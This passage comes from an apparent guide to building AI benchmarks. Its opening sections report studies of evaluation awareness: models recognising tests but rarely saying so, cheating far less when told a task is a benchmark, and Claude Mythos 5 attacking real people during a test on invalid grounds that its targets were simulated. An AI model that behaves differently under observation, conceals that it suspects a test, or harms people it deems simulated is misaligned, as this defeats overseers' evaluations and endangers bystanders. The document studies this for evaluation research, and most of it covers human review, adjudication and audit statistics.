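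Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven awareness does less harm if the same tasks occur in real use, because they would raise the same suspicion there and the test would still represent the model's behaviour. This argument holds only as long as the model can't find some other sign that the situation is real. It is also weaker for tasks that models don't yet do, because those tasks may become routine and stop looking like tests.

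### Voiced and unvoiced suspicion

AISI also measured how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. A language model searched their reasoning and replies for such remarks, and people checked what it flagged. The Opus 4.5 preview made such remarks in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

The simulating model can rewind a conversation and try another approach when the tested model shows suspicion, which complicates these figures. The last attempt tends to contain less suspicion than earlier ones, partly because the simulator determines which attempt is last. Souly and colleagues therefore kept separate figures for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over attempts.

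A model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's results for the later Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A benchmark builder who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that the tests were becoming more convincing.

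UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports a much higher figure. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

The 96% can't be compared directly with the earlier 12.7–36.3%, because the models and tests differed. Considering that a situation might be a test is also weaker than believing that it is one. In the earlier study, models often mentioned the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

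### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does elsewhere. This consistency, called evaluation invariance, matters more for the validity of a score than awareness does. In its audits, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness shaped a substantive choice. It judged that awareness had done so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

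One way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to tell it so and change nothing else. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does this by adding one line to the prompt for a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task is part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment is tentative, according to peralice, and the comparison comes from one environment. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some runs without the added line, its cheating rate when it suspects nothing could be higher than 34%.

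Artificial tests can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's objective shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A scenario that hints at the wrong purpose may therefore lower a model's score for reasons that wouldn't arise in real use.

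But a model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't excuse what it does. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

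### What human realism ratings show

Builders often defend generated scenarios with human ratings. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) assembled 904 scenarios from Petri, Bloom (another open-source generator of behavioural tests) and their own writing. In one, a user with a weak business plan cites experience at a startup accelerator to make the model drop its criticism. A hundred people rated 100 of the scenarios, with five ratings per scenario, and the mean "overall realism" score was 4.10 out of 5.

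That mean covers five qualities, some of which have little to do with realism. Clarity (4.35), relevance (4.23) and fit with the tested behaviour (4.17) raised the mean. Naturalness (3.91) and plausibility (3.86), the two closest to realism, scored lowest. Petrova and Burden attribute the low plausibility score to scenarios that deliberately attack the model, which users would rarely do. People had screened the generated scenarios for realism before the study. Without ratings of genuine conversations for comparison, it is hard to say how good a score of 3.9 is.

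The raters also judged whether a scenario was believable, whereas a model could assess whether it looked more like a test than like ordinary use. Each person rated about five scenarios, too few to notice a plot or phrase that recurs across hundreds, while a model's training data may include many published tests. The audit of Anthropic's questions shows how much human and machine judgements can differ, since people struggled with a distinction that a simple classifier made almost perfectly.

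Petrova and Burden also checked the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, against people on 50 scenarios. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score, but the judge and the people often disagreed about the reasons, as with the moral judgments in ETHICS. When marking which of the listed good behaviours a response had shown, the judge had an F1 of 0.69 against the human majority, but for the listed faults its F1 was only 0.11. Vague criteria may explain part of this disagreement.

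Newer methods therefore use models as well as people to judge realism. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a realism win rate based on whether the tested model can tell an audit from a real transcript. It also describes a filter in Petri 2.0 that scores each of the simulator's moves for realism and sends low-scoring moves back for revision. Such a filter can share the simulator's blind spots, as validators often do.

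Another approach builds tests from real conversations. LURE replays a real agent session and adds the test request at the end. Other methods take the beginning of a production conversation, remove identifying details, and have the new model continue it, which brings evaluation awareness close to its level in ordinary traffic. Using real conversations largely solves the problem of generated style, but they seldom contain the dangerous opportunities that a sabotage test needs, and adding one makes the task unusual again.

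## What human reviewers change when they start from a model's draft

Papers often describe a generated benchmark as human-verified, but the reviewers may have done different kinds of work. Some accept or reject drafted items, some edit them, and some label them without seeing the model's answer. The table shows what each kind of work can correct.

| Human work | What it can change | What it leaves as the model made it |
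|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting | Which drafted items stay | The wording and labels of those items, and the cases the model never wrote |
| Editing | Wording and labels, and the range of cases if editors may add items | Anything the editor finds good enough |
| Labelling without sight of the draft | The labels | The items themselves |

### Cases that rejection can't restore

Suppose a company has five types of customer, which make up 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the total. A model writes 1,000 customer messages for a benchmark, of which 70% represent the first type, 29% the second, 1% the third and none the last two. A reviewer who removes every flawed message still leaves the benchmark with no messages from the last two types, which make up 15% of customers.

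The reviewer could reject good messages to correct the balance among the other three types. But there are only 10 messages of the third type, so restoring the ratio of 40 to 30 to 15 would mean keeping just 27 of the first and 20 of the second, and discarding 94% of the drafts. Giving the rare messages more weight avoids discarding them, but those 10 messages would then determine more than a sixth of the score, and weighting can't make up for a type with no messages.

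The score also becomes less accurate, as it does when a generator leaves out questions that depend on a subtle clue. A customer service system that handles the last two types badly will look better than it is, however carefully people review the items. Reviewers may see nothing wrong, because generated items can look at least as good as human-written ones when judged individually, as a comparison using CondaQA and DROP questions found.

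### How much of a draft survives editing

Editors can rewrite a draft but often have little reason to. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand research papers, using real exchanges between peer reviewers and authors. Two models each turned the exchanges into questions and answers. Annotators saw both versions without the models' names, picked the better one, and wrote their own only if neither was adequate. The table shows who supplied the revised text in the parts of the benchmark that people checked.

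| | GLM-4-Plus | DeepSeek-V3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Answers | 12% | 22% | 66% |

Annotators replaced far more answers than questions, probably because an answer can be wrong. They could check each answer against the paper and what the authors had written. Many different questions about the same exchange would be adequate, so an editor has no reason to change a dull or typical one.

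Similarly, for *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, people rewrote 30–35% of the drafted questions but 80–100% of the reference answers to open-ended questions. Keeping most of the drafted questions is a problem for variety, because the questions determine what a benchmark tests. In RPC-Bench, human peer reviewers had already chosen the subjects, so the models mainly affected the wording. If a model had chosen the subjects as well, the same light editing would have preserved most of its choices.

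A rewrite rate is also a poor measure of how much editors changed, since fixing one word can count the same as rewriting the whole text. Edit distance is more informative. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, so "clinic" and "clinics" are 1 apart. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) applies it to arguments from citizen consultations that models had rewritten for clarity and people had then corrected. The corrected versions were closer to the citizens' original words than the models' drafts were, which suggests the editors undid some of the models' changes.

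### How suggested labels change people's answers

An editor may also come to agree with a draft simply because they read it first. This is anchoring, in which a suggestion someone has already seen influences their later judgment. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured it in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations.

The main part used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about community support and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as "employers" or "getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

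A control group worked without suggestions. The other annotators saw labels from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- a line of text below the quote, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same line with a note that the tags came from AI
- labels already highlighted on the form.

Without seeing suggestions, the control group's majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When suggestions were on screen, the majority chose 81–87% of them. This range across the three formats is narrow, so telling people the labels came from AI made little difference. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 had a smaller but still large effect, with 65% overlap.

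These changes made GPT-4 look much better at the task. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text, although GPT-4's answers were the same in both calculations. For the label "health education and support", F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

Anchoring can also make a rare category look common. The control group applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while the group that saw suggestions as plain text applied it to 19. It was by far the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions in the control group's labels, but as common as wanting to get back to normal in the other group's. Someone using the labels to plan a vaccination campaign could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets.

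Majority voting, which is meant to make labels more reliable, probably enlarged the effect. Suppose each annotator has a 45% chance of choosing a certain label alone and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested. If the five annotators choose independently, the chance that at least three pick it rises from 41% to 84%. A moderate influence on each annotator can therefore change many of the recorded labels.

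GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and 66–79 seconds with them. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra seconds.

It is less clear how many of the changed labels were wrong. Keeping 20 labels in mind is hard, so some suggestions may have reminded people of labels they would have missed. Annotators failed 11.6% of the simple comprehension checks, with no significant difference between the groups, so they hadn't stopped reading. Many quotes also had several defensible answers. The annotators were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subject, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions better.

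### Why agreement rises without better labels

Reviewers who see the same draft tend to agree more, which can happen because they all kept the same suggestion. Benchmark builders may mistake this agreement for a sign of quality. In the New York experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose was 8% when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

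Agreement between reviewers can rise while their accuracy falls. Suppose two people sort comments into two equally common categories, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comments. Now suppose a model that is right 70% of the time suggests a category for each comment, and each person accepts a random 70% of the suggestions without thinking and judges the rest alone. Each person's accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 73%, but their agreement rises to about 81% if the suggestions one accepts don't depend on which the other accepts.

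| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's accuracy | 80% | 73% |
| Agreement between the two | 68% | 81% |
| Comments that both get wrong | 4% | 18% |

Kappa would rise from 0.36 to 0.62, which in a paper would look like a clear improvement. But the extra mistakes follow the model's, so adding reviewers who see the same suggestions would not remove them.

Reviewers are also much better at noticing some errors than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions.

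Half of the participants had to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures. Overall accuracy barely changed, because they rejected fewer correct figures as well as fewer wrong ones. A bonus for the best performers didn't help, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Labels that are too general or miss an implied cue are more like the conceptual errors in this study than the garbled numbers, so reviewers will probably overlook many of them.

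Comparing reviewed labels with an existing answer key can't reliably show whether a model's help made them more accurate if the key and the model share mistakes. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an image classifier. The classifier was trained on labels from the same public collection as the answer key. Against that key, the classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a significant gain.

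Three doctors then reviewed the X-rays without seeing the earlier labels and found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to grade. On the other 27, the classifier's help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The smaller number of images makes a real gain harder to detect, and the doctors agreed poorly before they discussed the cases (a kappa of 0.38 on whether arthritis was present). Still, most of the apparent benefit came from images where the doctors could not support either answer.

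### Whether training protects reviewers

Anchoring also affects trained people who follow detailed rules. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) worked with five students who had spent months marking the grammar of English sentences. The students linked each word to the word it depends on and named the relation, such as subject or object. The team made three answer keys for 360 sentences. For one, a student started from scratch and a second student reviewed the work. For the other two, students corrected the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG.

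The table shows the share of words for which each parser got both the link and the relation right.

| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| People starting from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| People correcting Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| People correcting RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human key, but each outscored the other against the key that people had made by correcting its output. Each parser also scored higher against the key made from the other's output than against the human key, so anchoring biased the corrected keys towards machine output in general as well as towards the particular parser.

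In this study, a student who had not worked on the sentence also compared the labels without knowing their origin, and preferred the human version in 57–64% of the disagreements. That figure rose to 74–85% when reviewers had approved a label that only one parser had proposed. It was 52–58% when both parsers had proposed the approved label, so many of those labels may have been reasonable alternatives.

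Subject experts can also anchor on a model's suggestions. In Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), *The LLM Effect*, four policy specialists assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Their average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its choices. Unlike the crowdworkers, they also worked much faster with suggestions, reading 225 words a minute instead of 96.

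The same specialists had first drawn up the list of topics. Two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and mostly merged or deleted topics, ending with 12. The other two worked without suggestions and produced 27, many of them more specific. The four then agreed on a list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed completely, including policing and surveillance. With only two people in each pair, the difference in length may partly reflect individual habits. But the topics GPT-4 missed were mostly rare, and reviewers who only tidy up a draft are least likely to restore rare topics.

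Experience may still reduce anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. A common measure of influence in such studies is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. More experienced experts relied on it less, and time pressure made everyone rely on it more. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one.

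### When reviewers restored what the machine had lost

People correcting a machine's output can also recover variety. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) studies this using FrameNet, which groups words by the scene, or frame, they bring to mind. "Buy" and "sell", for instance, belong to different frames because they present the same transaction from different sides.

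Five trained annotators marked the frames in 311 sentences from Brazilian television news. LOME, a parser built on a language model, labelled the same sentences, and the annotators then corrected its output, each taking sentences they had not worked on before.

| | People alone | Machine alone | People correcting the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different frames per sentence | 3.80 | 2.50 | 3.74 |
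| Different frames per document | 67.9 | 52.7 | 80.9 |

The per-document figures overstate the benefit of starting from a draft, because the annotators left more sentences unlabelled when they worked from scratch. In the four documents where both versions covered the same number of sentences, the totals were closer, at 309 frames from scratch and 330 from the machine's draft. Either way, the annotators recovered the variety the machine had lost. Starting from the draft saved them little time, taking 13 minutes per sentence instead of 15.

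On average, the annotators accepted only 6.6% of LOME's annotations unchanged, altered 65% and deleted 20%. About 10% of the annotations in the final version were new. The draft still influenced the corrected version, which was slightly closer to LOME's output (0.78) than to the version people had made from scratch (0.75) on a measure of similarity in meaning.

### What may explain the difference

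Expertise alone can't explain why the FrameNet annotators did so much better than the crowdworkers, since the grammar students and policy specialists were trained too. The freedom to add labels can't explain it either, since the crowdworkers could tick any of the 20 labels, and the policy specialists could have added topics to GPT-4's list but mostly didn't.

The rules of the task may matter more. FrameNet's guidelines require a label for every word that evokes a known frame, so annotators have to look for missing labels as well as check existing ones. LOME's output was also visibly incomplete. It included only 34% of the required details about who or what takes part in each scene, so annotators had to work on nearly every annotation. GPT-4's suggestions looked finished, so people could accept them as they were.

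The two experiments also measured different things. Belcavello and colleagues mainly counted how many frames people used, while Schroeder and colleagues measured how closely people followed the model. Reviewers could add many frames that a machine had missed and still keep its choice wherever it seemed plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that overreliance on automated output appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same people the same drafts and vary only whether they are required to search for omissions.

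### Getting human judgment before the draft

The surest way to include cases that a generator leaves out is to have people write them. The writers should work before they see any generated items, or they may copy the same few patterns. In the customer service example, a builder could still use generated messages for the two common types and pay people to write only the other three, which make up 30% of real messages.

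The builder first has to know that these types exist, and can find out from a fairly small sample of real data. A random sample of 60 customer messages has a 95% chance of including at least one from a type that makes up 5% of the total. The builder can then set quotas from the real shares, so that a benchmark of 1,000 messages contains 400, 300, 150, 100 and 50 of the five types. If the generator can't write convincing messages for a quota, people write them instead. Quotas don't guarantee variety within a type, though, since a generator could fill the last quota with 50 versions of the same complaint.

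For labels, the remedy is for annotators to record their own answer before they see the model's. The builder can then show them the model's answer and let them revise theirs, but should keep both their first and revised answers. If 30 of 200 labels change, and 28 of those move towards the model's answer, the builder can have someone else examine the 28. When the benchmark will test the model that suggested the labels, or a closely related one, the first answers are the safer reference. Anyone who settles disagreements later should also record an answer before reading the model's explanation, which can influence them too.

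Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used this order in *WhoSaidIt* to label what short sentences in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. Annotators made their own judgments first. A senior expert then checked some of the cases where a model disagreed, which helped find details the annotators had overlooked. The model still had some influence on the first judgments, because GPT-4o had helped develop the annotators' guidelines.

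*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports that two annotators took about 50% longer to label the emotions in short texts blind, without seeing a model's labels. Agreement was only slightly lower, so the researchers went back to showing the labels for the remaining 160 texts. But agreement can stay similar even when the labels change. A builder who doesn't have time to label everything blind could label a random sample that way and compare how often each label occurs with and without the model's draft. In the New York experiment, that comparison would have shown that one label went from 4 uses to 19.

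## How adjudication works and which errors it leaves

When people label an item without seeing a draft and their labels differ, an adjudicator decides which label enters the benchmark. Adjudication can also expose a flaw in the instructions that affects many other items. But builders usually adjudicate only items whose labels differ, so if every annotator makes the same mistake, it stays in the benchmark.

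### The procedure step by step

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) describes how to prepare guidelines before the main annotation starts. The first draft defines each category and includes an "I don't know" option, so that annotators don't have to force an unclear text into a category. At least two experts independently label a sample of perhaps 40 to 50 texts, measure their agreement and discuss the disagreements. They then revise the guidelines, for example by merging two categories, and label again. Two rounds are usually enough, and the paper recommends a kappa of at least 0.8.

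To settle the labels of a whole benchmark, a builder can extend this routine:

1. At least two people label each item without seeing each other's labels or a model's.
2. The builder compares the labels and sets aside the items on which they differ.
3. Each annotator writes down a reason that points to particular words in the item.
4. Someone who has not labelled the item records their own answer, reads the reasons and decides.
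5. If the same kind of conflict keeps coming up, the builder revises the guidelines.
6. Annotators relabel every item that the new rule affects.

Relabelling has to include items the annotators agreed on. Suppose that under the new rule, a patient who starts bringing a relative to appointments counts as "wary". Both annotators may have labelled several such patients "satisfied", so there would have been no disagreement to flag those cases.

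Hiding the model's verdict from annotators matters most when the model is wrong. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), an annotator judged whether evidence supported a model's answers without knowing a checker model's verdicts. The sample deliberately included ten items with corrupted reasoning that the checker had accepted. The annotator accepted only one of them, and the researchers used the annotator's blind labels as the main human reference.

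Written reasons help the adjudicator check a label against the text, but they are weak evidence of why the annotator chose it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice. In 200 cases the researchers secretly swapped in the response they had rejected, and people missed the swap 91% of the time. An annotator may therefore give a fluent reason for a label they never chose.

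### Four causes of disagreement

Two labels can differ for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The examples in the table are constructed.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One annotator overlooks the word "not" | Reread the item and correct the label |
| Unclear guideline | Nobody has said whether a sarcastic remark about a clinic counts as distrust | Add a rule and relabel |
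| Different abstraction levels | "Distrust" and "distrust after mistreatment at a clinic" | Record both levels if the text supports them |
| Real ambiguity | "I don't go to that clinic any more" could mean distrust or a change of address | Keep both labels |

An error usually disappears once someone points to the words that the other person missed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had two experts judge whether short texts were consistent with their sources, then discuss their disagreements. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.85. In 69% of the changes, an expert switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because the other had found a contradiction. This imbalance would be less expected if one expert had simply been giving in to the other.

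If a guideline is unclear, the same two labels conflict on many similar items. Real ambiguity remains even after the guideline is clarified. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates ambiguity from error in a task where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the first round, annotators explain each label they assign. In the second, they judge whether each pairing of label and explanation is valid. If two different labels both have valid explanations, the item has more than one defensible answer. GPT-4 was the best automatic method tested for finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

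A majority vote treats all four causes as error. If two annotators write "distrust" and one writes a more specific label, the vote discards a correct detail.

### Settling conflicts over hallucinations

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used adjudication to test existing human labels for hallucination, meaning content in a summary that its source article doesn't support. The labels covered 235 news summaries from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported phrase they found.

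Items qualified for adjudication if at least one model disagreed with the dataset label. There were 41 such items in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval, but the researchers adjudicated only the first 100 from SummEval. Two people judged each item independently, agreeing on 88% of the QAGS-C items and 83% of the SummEval items, and then discussed their disagreements.

The table shows how often they overturned the dataset label, converted from the published percentages.

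| Who disagreed with the dataset label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini alone | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Total | 22 of 41 | 78 of 100 |

With the new labels, GPT's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. On SummEval, the researchers estimated gains of 2.3 points for GPT and 3.8 for Gemini by assuming that the other 142 disputed items would turn out like the first 100. But the counts in the table imply gains of about 6 and 11 points, which would put Gemini ahead of GPT instead of slightly behind. The first 100 items may also differ from the rest, since they weren't a random sample.

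The adjudicators were two of the study's authors, who used their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, they took a majority vote of five labels: the dataset's, the two models' and their own two. So when both models disagreed with the dataset, only one adjudicator had to agree with the models to overturn the dataset's label.

Nobody rechecked the items on which the dataset and both models agreed, so the share of items with three-way agreement could not have fallen. On QAGS-C it rose from 82.6% to 88.9%. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* warns against the same practice, which it calls "discrepant resolution". In its example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients. After a definitive test settles the other nine, the new test appears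 to be right for 219 patients, or 99.5%. But both tests are wrong for seven of the patients on whom they agree, so the new test's real accuracy is 96.4%.

The guidance adds that even settling disputed items by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. On QAGS-C, GPT matched the dataset label on only 8 of the 41 disputed items. Coin flips would have raised that to 20.5 on average and increased its accuracy by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3 points it gained from adjudication. Gemini would have gained 3.6 points from coin flips, compared with 8.5 from adjudication. The study is therefore decent evidence that the original labels understated Gemini's accuracy, but GPT's gain was no larger than chance would produce.

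### Were the models right or persuasive?

The adjudicators saw the dataset label with no explanation, but they saw each model's verdict with a reason and, if the verdict was hallucination, a quoted phrase. Any visible suggestion can anchor an adjudicator's judgement, and this supporting detail gave the models' verdicts a further advantage over the label.

Some of the evidence suggests that the models were right. A quoted phrase is easy to check against the article, and the adjudicators did not always defer to the models. They rejected GPT's verdict in 11 of the 12 QAGS-C cases where only GPT gave that verdict. In SummEval, both models found a hallucination in 34 summaries that the dataset labelled consistent because three experts had each given them full marks. The adjudicators agreed with the models on all 34.

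However, in the 11 cases that GPT lost, it had found nothing wrong, while Gemini had quoted a supposed hallucination. The adjudicators chose "hallucinated" in 83% of the QAGS-C conflicts and 73% of the SummEval ones. They may have sided with whichever model pointed to a specific flaw, and a model that considers a summary accurate has no phrase to quote. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that model-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people rated it.

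In the study by Nahum and colleagues, experts decided similar conflicts between original and model labels without seeing either label. They worked with four other datasets from TRUE, the collection that also supplied the labels for QAGS-C and SummEval. The published rates imply that they sided with the models in about 46% of conflicts overall, and in 28% to 62% depending on the dataset. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong in more than two-thirds of conflicts.

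So models find real errors in human labels, and persuasion can't explain all of the overturned labels. The blind rate was lower than the 54% and 78% in the newer study, but the datasets and models also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of persuasion. Researchers could measure it by having one group of adjudicators settle the conflicts blind and another group settle the same conflicts with access to the models' reasons.

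### Sending only disputed items to people

In routing by disagreement, a person checks an item only if the available labels or ratings conflict. This saves so much work that benchmark builders have made it a regular part of quality control.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) used adjudication on the 11,435 multiple-choice safety questions in *SafetyBench*, roughly 3,500 of which ChatGPT had written. They sampled 100 questions at random from those on which GPT-4 gave the recorded answer and found 97 correct. They then rechecked only the questions on which GPT-4 gave a different answer. Two authors checked each one, and a third stepped in if they disagreed.

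GPT-4 scored about 89% on the finished benchmark, so there were probably around 10,000 questions where it matched the answer key and nobody rechecked the answer. If 3% of these were faulty, as in the sample of 100, that would be about 300 questions, but with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 850. Any wrong answers in the key for these questions favour GPT-4, because it gave the same answers. Such errors can't explain GPT-4's lead of about nine points over the next model, but they could determine which model ranks higher when scores are closer.

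A newer system uses quality ratings from models to choose which items people review. AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, assembled QIMMA, a collection of more than 52,000 items from 14 Arabic benchmarks. Two models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated each item on ten yes-or-no criteria. Native speakers reviewed an item if either model gave it less than 7 out of 10 or if the two ratings differed widely.

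They rewrote coding tasks instead of discarding them. Of the other items, they discarded 588, or about 1.1%. Three-quarters of those came from ArabicMMLU, a collection of school exam questions, and in some of its subjects more than 80% of the items failed. The faults included missing answers, questions with no correct option and questions that treated a stereotype about a nation as the right answer.

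These faults are worth removing, but the number of discarded items doesn't measure how many bad ones both models approved. Every criterion counts equally, so an item that both models fail on three criteria can still score 7 and never be reviewed by a person. Validators' errors are often correlated, so if both models share a mistaken belief about Moroccan law, they may approve a question with the wrong answer.

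A better design also sends human reviewers some of the items on which the model judges agree. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) used two sets of items for human review: a hard set, which included both items that two model judges disagreed on and items they agreed on, and a natural set, sampled in natural proportions. The reviewers saw none of the judges' labels or reasons. The weakest judge matched the reviewers on 67% of the hard set and 79% of the natural set, so a builder who looked only at the hard set would have underestimated how often that judge agreed with the reviewers.

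### Estimating the errors that remain

When only disagreements go to an adjudicator, a small random audit of the agreed items helps estimate how many errors remain. Suppose a person and a model label 1,000 items independently and agree on 850, and an adjudicator settles the other 150 perfectly. The builder then has someone check 100 random items from the 850, and that person finds 6 wrong labels.

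If 6% of the 850 labels are wrong, there are about 51 errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 106. Correcting the 6 that the audit found would leave about 45. An audit that found no errors would still be compatible with about 25 among the 850, because a random sample of 100 would miss all 25 about 5% of the time.

A larger audit would narrow the interval. If the builder checked 400 items and found 24 errors, the estimate would again be 51, but the interval would be about 37 to 65. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) found in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that projects rarely justify their sample sizes and usually report the error rate as a single number. They recommend exact confidence intervals, which can differ slightly from the approximate ones used here.

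If the builder only needs to know whether a batch is good enough, they can use acceptance sampling, as factories do. Klie and colleagues found that it can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate. The builder sets a limit in advance, such as accepting a batch if at most 2 of 100 sampled labels are wrong. With that limit, a batch with 1% errors passes about 92% of the time, and one with 6% errors passes about 6% of the time.

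The sample has to be random. If the auditor picks items that look suspicious or that an error-detection program has flagged, the audit will find more mistakes but will not give a fair estimate of how many there are. A random sample contains few items from a rare category, so it is safer to check every item in that category separately.

### Correcting an average score

A random sample can also correct a benchmark's average score without anyone having to relabel the rest. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for scores that come from a model judge:

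corrected score = average score from all model labels + (average human score − average model score in the sample)

Suppose a model judge marks 5,000 chatbot answers and accepts 84% of them. People then mark a random 200 of those answers and accept 77%, while the judge accepted 85% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate on this sample is 8 points too high, so the corrected score is 0.84 + (0.77 − 0.85) = 0.76.

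The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. A better judge makes the result more precise. If the 8-point gap comes from 20 answers that only the judge accepted and 4 that only the people accepted, the margin of error is about 4.8 points, compared with 5.8 from the 200 human marks alone. Getting a margin of 4.8 points without the judge would take about 300 human marks.

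The gain disappears if the judge is little better than guessing. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how useful they are. The method can also do worse than the human marks alone if there are very few human marks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that requires at least 15.

Adjudicated conflicts can't serve as the sample because labels differ much more often there than elsewhere. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, although some newer ones relax this assumption.

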